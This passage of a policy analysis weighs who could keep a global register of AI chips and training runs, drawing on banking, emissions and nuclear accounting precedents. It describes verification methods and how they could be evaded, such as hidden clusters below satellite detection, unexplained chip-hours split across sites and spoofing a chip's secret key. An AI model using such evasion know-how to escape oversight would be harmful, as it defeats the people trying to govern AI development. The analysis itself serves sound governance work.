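A banking office, like a chip, can be in one country and belong to a company from another. The BIS, an organisation owned by central banks, therefore publishes two sets of figures. Its *Locational banking statistics* group figures by the country where the office is, while its consolidated statistics group them by the bank's nationality and treat all its offices as one.

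Suppose the head office of a German bank lends $100 million to its London branch, which lends the money to a company in Brazil. A second German bank has a London branch that lends $100 million to a British company. The cross-border claims in the locational statistics and the foreign claims in the consolidated ones would be (in millions of dollars):

| Loan | Locational: claims across a border | Consolidated: German banks' foreign claims |
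|---|---|---|
| German head office to its London branch | 100 | 0 |
| London branch to Brazilian company | 100 | 100 |
| London branch to British company | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The totals agree only because of the numbers chosen. The locational figure includes lending within a banking group, which helps in following money between countries, so somebody worried about a sudden outflow from Britain needs this figure. The consolidated figure leaves out that lending but includes the London branch's loan to the British borrower, because a German bank would bear the loss if the borrower failed. The German supervisor therefore needs the consolidated figure.

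BIS (2024) treats the two views as complementary, and the same reasoning supports keeping both location and ownership ledgers for chips. But neither set of banking figures identifies the customer behind a subsidiary. BIS notes that few international data sets trace both the lender and the borrower to their parent groups, and that supervisors rely on confidential data to do so. The two chip ledgers would likewise fail to identify the Chinese developer that rented chips in Malaysia.

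The BIS guide also tells banks to record a loan to a movable asset, such as a ship, under the country where the asset's owner resides. It lists a bank's change of nationality as a common cause of sudden jumps in the figures. Similarly, if a large cloud company moved its headquarters to another country, hundreds of thousands of chips would change country in an ownership ledger without being physically moved, and readers would need a note explaining why.

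### Reductions that two countries could claim

Officials calculate most of a national greenhouse gas inventory by multiplying an activity, such as the tonnes of coal burned, by a factor for the gas that each tonne releases. A wrong factor shifts every figure that depends on it, as a wrong utilisation rate does in estimates of training compute. Foreign experts review the methods and can ask a government to correct them.

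Countries report emissions from fuel sold for international flights and shipping on a separate line, outside their national totals, because governments never agreed whose emissions these were. The separate line at least keeps these emissions visible until someone decides where they belong. Compute spread over several countries could drop out of national totals in the same way.

Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement of 2015, one country can pay for an emissions cut in another and count it towards its own target. Suppose country A cuts its emissions from 100 million tonnes to 90 million and sells the reduction to country B, which emits 50 million. If both claim it, A reports 90 million and B reports 40 million, and their total of 130 million is 10 million below what they emit. The agreement therefore requires a "corresponding adjustment", in which the seller adds the 10 million back to its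 own figure. A then reports 100 million and B reports 40 million, which add up to the correct total of 140 million.

The adjustment applies only to the figures that countries compare with their targets. The inventories still record emissions where they took place, at 90 and 50. Compute ledgers could use the same separation. Each host country would list the chips on its soil, and a second account would subtract what foreigners rent and add it to the renters' countries. Both would give the same world total, but if one government failed to record its subtraction or addition, the second account would be wrong. Any world total should therefore come from the first.

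Governments agreed the main rules for these adjustments in 2021, six years after the agreement, and settled the rest in 2024. They had strong reasons to disagree because the rules affected money. Compute quotas would cause similar disputes, but a purely statistical register might avoid them.

### Where AI chips differ

Chips should be easier to count than nuclear material because fewer companies are involved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Britain alone has 67 material balance areas, plus more than 130 universities, small firms and other minor holders of nuclear material. By contrast, reports from five American companies would cover most of the world's AI compute.

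With so few companies, each one's errors matter more. A 3% error in Google's report alone would equal five of the 29,000-chip clusters used in earlier examples. Confidentiality is also harder to protect, because if a single company owns nearly all the chips in a small country, publishing the national total reveals the company's figure.

Chips also go out of date quickly, while plutonium barely changes. Decay removed only about 0.5 kg of the 3,784 kg of plutonium at Japan's reprocessing plants in 2025. An unmatched shipment of plutonium is still worth tracing after ten years, but few people would care about a missing H100 by then. British nuclear operators report changes monthly, which would be slow for chips, because makers ship enough in a month for some 50 such clusters.

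This rapid turnover would make a chip register much easier to start. The IAEA had to begin with each country's existing stock and either trust or verify the initial report. A chip register could begin by recording new chips at the factory and wait for older ones to become a small share of the total. If the world's stock keeps doubling every nine months, it will be eight times as large after 27 months, so chips made before the register opened will be at most an eighth of the total. If growth slows, the old stock will matter for longer. Fifteen years of negotiations, as with derivatives, would lose this advantage, because the register would miss every generation of chips made in the meantime.

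A more serious difference is that chips can be used remotely. Nobody in Shanghai can use plutonium stored in Sellafield, so the nuclear accounts only have to record a host and an owner. A chip also has a user, who may change every hour. Banking is the closest comparison, since a bank can lend to someone abroad, but a loan normally has a contract that names the borrower and lasts for months or years. The plutonium accounts can therefore serve as a model for recording location and ownership, but not use.

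Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would also have less evidence than nuclear inspectors do. Nuclear work leaves physical traces, and the IAEA has found man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites in Iran. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat while it runs, but chips leave no residue that inspectors could swab for after the chips are removed.

Training runs are even less like anything in these systems. Emissions are the closest match, because both are amounts of activity over a period and both usually have to be calculated. But carbon dioxide stays in the air, where scientists can measure the rise and compare it with the world's reported emissions. Computing operations leave no comparable trace, so the evidence of a run is in billing records, machine logs and whatever the developer has saved. If the companies have deleted these by the time a register's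 staff request them, the run may be impossible to reconstruct.

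## Who could keep a global register

Someone would have to collect the records of a training run while they still exist, and proposals differ on who should do it. The candidates range from a new agency with its own inspectors to researchers who work from company accounts. Each can be judged on whether it could get the data, cover most of the world's chips (including China's), check the entries and protect secrets. Cost also matters, as does whether rival governments would believe the register.

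### A treaty agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes one version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the largest models, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries the agency had not found compliant.

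The chip register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would record each chip from the factory through every sale until its destruction. If a chip went missing, the last holder on record would be responsible, so every seller would have a reason to check its buyers. Member governments would also exchange limited totals for the data centres and large cloud jobs on their territory.

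This would be a cheap way to get good data, but all six companies are American or Taiwanese. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The register would then leave out Huawei's chips and stop tracking foreign chips once they entered China. The agency could also be slow to gain real powers. The IAEA had existed for thirteen years before governments agreed on its model rules for inspections.

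The 2025 paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an international technical body keep two registers. One would record factories' output and sales, and the other would record the locations and declared purposes of finished chips. Inspectors would check the entries against factory logs, customs papers and large buyers' purchase records during regular and surprise visits.

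The paper concedes that this body might have no formal authority over governments. The body would raise the alarm, and national authorities would then seize undeclared chips or cut off the offender's supply of chipmaking tools and software. That threat could work well against a company or a small importing country. It would be weaker against the United States, which supplies much of the software, or China, which already can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

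The most demanding plan comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an Executive Council, initially just the two countries, that would decide unanimously. A technical body under the council would track the chips and verify their use.

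With China as a founder, this register could cover far more than an allied one could. But the council also approves "challenge inspections", visits to sites where somebody suspects a violation. If approval has to be unanimous, either country could apparently veto a visit to its own territory. Both would remain free to gather intelligence on each other, which would make a veto less damaging but move part of the checking outside the shared system.

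MIRI's researchers acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. A register without a halt would be a much smaller commitment for them, and the plan begins with confidence-building and transparency measures.

### A coalition, or the United States alone

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without worldwide membership if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow chip sales only to members. Non-members could still rent members' chips remotely, but the treaty's agency would monitor what they did. Countries would therefore have a reason to join, and the register could include the computing rented by those that didn't.

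The argument is persuasive for chips that the coalition makes, but a coalition without China cannot control Huawei's production. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, but that is still about a million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 30 of the 29,000-chip clusters used in earlier examples. Belfield also expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent a system that allows only some countries to have advanced chips.

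The United States could start sooner than any coalition because it can demand sales records from Nvidia, Google and other American chip companies without negotiating a treaty. Only American officials would see the register unless they chose to publish it. They would know a great deal about first sales and less about resale and foreign use, for the reasons given in the discussion of export licences.

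Trust is the larger difficulty. If the United States kept the register, it would also be responsible for the largest entry, since nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is there. Foreign governments would have no way to check that entry. They might use the register if there were no better one, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as evidence that the United States was respecting a limit.

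### A non-profit, auditors and researchers

OHGOOD, a non-profit body, would keep a register of who owns AI chips and which chips are sold, rented or scrapped. Manufacturers would send it each new chip's identifier. Buyers would have to confirm purchases, because a seller could otherwise report a sale and keep the chip. Companies would report sales and rentals within about a week, and chips bought in small numbers for purposes such as gaming would be removed from the register. By default, anyone could read the register.

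A non-profit can't fine anybody, so the proposal includes a deposit. The manufacturer would pay perhaps 5% of a chip's price, and the register would pay the money out in five yearly instalments to whoever owned the chip at the time. For a $40,000 chip, each instalment would be $400. The owner of 29,000 such chips would collect $11.6 million a year by keeping the entries correct, and staff could use unclaimed payments to decide where to look for missing chips.

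The deposit is a clever incentive for ordinary companies, but a smuggler who can make more than $2,000 on each chip would give it up. Some government would probably also have to make the manufacturers pay it. OHGOOD's management would be independent, but its data would still depend on national laws.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that each AI company regularly report how it divided its compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. The purpose is to slow the most advanced AI development, for example by limiting research to 10% of a company's compute. Lifland would like the reports to be public but considers verification more important.

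Such reports would show what the chips are doing, which a chip register does not. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is divided as declared, and rule out hidden compute. Ruling out hidden compute is hard for anyone hired to examine a single company, because the chips could belong to a cloud provider in another country. A global chip register would make it easier. The reports would cover only the companies that took part, and the five leading developers together use less than a third of the world's AI compute.

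Independent researchers such as those at Epoch AI already publish estimates of sales, owners, users and large data centres. Their work costs little, anyone can examine their reasoning, and they have access to few secrets that could leak. But they can't demand invoices or enter buildings, so they are better suited to checking someone else's register than to keeping the official one.

### Linked national registers with a small core

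The last candidate is a division of labour between governments and a shared office. Each government would keep a full register with addresses, customers and contracts, and send the office an extract. The extract would contain only the chip types, identifiers, countries and operation counts needed to remove duplicates and add up split runs. The office would also publish national totals and tell governments when their entries disagreed.

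National registers could scramble each serial number with a shared secret key before sending it, so the office wouldn't need to hold the numbers themselves. The same chip would always produce the same code, so the office could still find duplicates. A member with the key could unscramble the codes by trying possible serial numbers, so scrambling protects better against thieves than against other members.

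Storage would cost very little, since a list of 42 million chips at 200 bytes an entry would take up about 8 gigabytes. Most of the money would go on national inspectors and on staff to sort out mismatches, and poorer countries might need help paying for both.

Belfield suggests modest first steps, including a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits and a technical working group on what data centres should report and how governments could share that information.

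The shared office's weakness is that it could detect contradictory entries but not false ones that were consistent with every other record. If China entered half its chips and no other country had a record of the rest, the total would be wrong and the office would not know. China might find this system easier to join for that reason. The system is still the most practical starting point, because it would produce useful totals before governments had agreed on inspections or limits, and they could add inspectors later.

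On the six tests, the candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Keeper | Access to data | Coverage | Power to check | Protection of secrets | Cost | Trust by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agency | Good | Wide if China joins | Strong, if members admit inspectors | At some risk in inspections | High | High if rivals run it jointly |
| Coalition without China | Good for members | Most chips, but few of China's | Strong among members | Good among allies | Medium | Low in China |
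| United States alone | Very good for first sales | Most new chips, but not Huawei's | Strong at home only | Good for the United States | Low | Low |
| Non-profit | Depends on laws and deposits | Uneven | Weak | Poor if the list is public | Low to medium | Medium |
| Audited companies | Very good for use | Participants only | Good at known sites | Depends on the auditors | Medium | Depends on the auditors |
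| Researchers | Mostly public sources | Wide but approximate | None | Little at risk | Low | Medium |
| Linked registers | As good as national laws | Wide if China joins | National inspectors only | Good, since details stay at home | Medium | Medium |

### How far the proposed limits differ

The keeper's job also depends on what governments want to control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that describe verification or enforcement in detail. Four of them set a strict limit on training compute: the MIRI agreement, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

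| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Clusters controlled above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

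The remaining four concentrate on methods of verification and leave the limit open.

The strictest limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a thousandth of the loosest, 10^27. A cluster of 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass the first in about a day but would need nearly three years to reach the second. The argument for a low limit in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerously capable model would take. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for the same ability to about a third each year, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when an agreement takes effect will be more capable than one trained with that much today. A serious drawback is that a 10^24 limit would have outlawed the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

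The proposals are much more alike on registers. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, seven of the eight include a register of chip locations. The exception is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, although its second register would record locations too. Some similarity is to be expected because the comparison includes only proposals with detailed enforcement measures. Still, the similarity suggests that governments could start recording chips before they agree on a limit.

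### Finding chips and checking entries

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends that inspectors start with a list of chips and look for them, rather than search buildings for chips. Few companies make the chips, whereas a secret data centre may look like any other building. Training methods that link several sites also make small data centres more useful to anyone trying to cheat.

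The figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collect support this advice. The last two columns below assume H100s at 40% utilisation:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months |
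| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years |

In one study of sites that nobody had tried to hide, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if an owner concealed a site, nobody could confidently rule out a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 100,000, though the larger one would be hard to hide.

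All three cluster limits in the earlier table are therefore too low for satellites to enforce. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, but points out that such a cluster would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach that total in a month.

The cost also depends on the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of them may not contain AI chips. An agency could visit every site above 10 megawatts once a year, but visiting every site above 0.1 megawatts would require a far larger staff or a rule that moved chips into fewer buildings.

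For declared chips, simple inspections could start now if governments admitted the inspectors. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect removals. Checking every chip would be unnecessary. If a share f of the listed chips is missing and an inspector looks for n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

At Megaspeed, where 37% of the imported chips were missing, a random check of ten serial numbers from the import records would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip. To detect a missing cluster of 29,000 chips in a world list of 20 million with 95% confidence, inspectors would need to check only about 2,100 chips at random. This method works only if inspectors can visit any chip they choose, and it doesn't find chips that were never on the list.

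Chips might eventually report their own positions. A chip would answer a coded message, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was, because signals can't travel faster than light. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place.

Training runs need a different check, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The unverified hours should then be too few for a prohibited run. Suppose a site has 29,000 H100s, which provide about 63 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so inspectors would have to verify 89% of the hours to rule out a run of that size. For 10^24 FLOP, they would have to verify 99%.

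Whoever keeps the register must also add up the unexplained hours across sites. If ten such sites each left 5% of their hours unexplained, no single site's unexplained hours would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but together they would be enough for four. A national inspector who saw only two of the ten sites would find nothing wrong.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how data centres use their chips. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could provide separate evidence, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

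Governments could use the three human methods with relatively little preparation, although they work less well if the staff are loyal or frightened. A determined government could probably still get round the technical methods. Inspectors could, for instance, repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they examined need years of research. One of the more promising is the secure processor described earlier, which would sit beside each AI chip. It might take less than two years to design and test, and engineers could then fit it to existing chips.

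Checks that rely on cloud companies' co-operation are more developed. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Ansari also finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed.

### Secrets, targets and power

Companies may object that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The American drug industry used this argument in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Belfield answers that inspectors could visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors use tools that compare declared and actual work without revealing the model, data or code.

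These answers are good enough for a chip register, because the number and type of a company's chips reveal little about its methods. A list of current training runs is more sensitive, since a competitor could learn when to expect a new model and how large it would be. The keeper could publish totals for each country and delay the details for a year or more.

Military secrets are harder to accommodate. MIRI's researchers accept that verification could leak sensitive information and consider the risk worth taking to prevent human extinction. That argument will not reassure a government that doubts the danger. A government could declare how many military chips it has without saying where they are, but nobody could check the figure. A complete exemption, like the one for weapons material in the nuclear accounts, would give every government an obvious place to hide chips.

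Thieves and attackers would learn little about the largest data centres from a register, because satellite images already show them. The danger is greater for small sites and for chips in transit, where a thief could steal a valuable load from a single lorry. OHGOOD's planners suggest delaying publication, removing sensitive entries or combining them into totals. These measures would make the register less public than they prefer, but a keeper that holds the details in confidence would still have all of them.

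Published totals might also frighten a country that is behind into buying more chips. The planners answer that openness has generally reduced tension in arms control, as when governments let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because a country can order more chips much faster than it can build up an army.

The objection about concentrated power is more serious. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, especially if the devices that monitor chips can also switch them off. They would require several parties to approve any shutdown. MIRI's researchers agree that governments could misuse powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligent system. They also recommend shared control,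 narrow legal powers and openness.

MIRI's comparison is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence soon, but the safeguards are useful whether or not it arrives. A register that records chips is much less dangerous than one that can also disable them, and a shared office that held no addresses or customers' names would have little information to abuse. MIRI's council would give two governments a great deal of information about everybody else, which other countries could reasonably dislike even if they supported the limits.

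### Whether existing records are enough

A sceptic could accept all these replies and still be right that broad comparisons don't need a new register. Exporting governments have licence files, companies publish accounts, and Epoch AI's estimates already show which countries and companies are ahead.

The existing records are much weaker evidence about particular chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that researchers have attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's figures to named companies, and that the catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the 20.2 million. Of the 4.5 million not attributed to named companies, 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies as a group and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten suspect that further work could identify most of these owners but would still leave around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted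 for.

That is enough for 34 clusters of 29,000 H100s. MIRI's researchers also reject registering only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. An agency enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to count old chips too, although a statistical office could sensibly ignore them for a few years.

Even a treaty may not produce a complete inventory. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* concedes that checks may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines the effort to gather its chips into monitored sites. The draft adds intelligence gathering and challenge inspections for this case. Whoever keeps the treaty's register would therefore still need the outside estimates that sceptics prefer, to compare with governments' declarations.

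### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the newest international commitment, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It has nothing to do with counting compute. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

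They promised to develop a common framework for testing the most advanced models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository. They also agreed to share information about serious incidents, and developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models. The declaration does not require signatories to report chips or training runs, or to pool compute data. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak.

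A reporting duty among these signatories would have left out most of the world's compute anyway. The United States and China didn't sign, and neither did Nvidia, TSMC, Google, Amazon or Meta.

The earlier summit commitments that Belfield describes were also about risk. The British government published a report on AI's dangers for the first summit, at Bletchley Park. At the next, in Seoul, governments planned to define levels of risk that would be unacceptable without safeguards, and sixteen companies promised to publish their safety policies. The Paris declaration mentions the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting and a UN Security Council meeting of September 2026 as groundwork for co-operation, but doesn't mention any existing scheme for sharing compute data. In April 2026, Ansari described the international proposals for governing compute as conceptual or in early negotiation.

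National rules don't yet produce compute figures reliable enough for a shared register. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures from developers, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

The shared repository in the Paris declaration comes closest to being a place to record such figures. The signatories intend it for test results, but a report on a model could also state how much compute went into training it and in which countries. The signatories could add this information without a new treaty or agency, but it would cover only the companies that signed.
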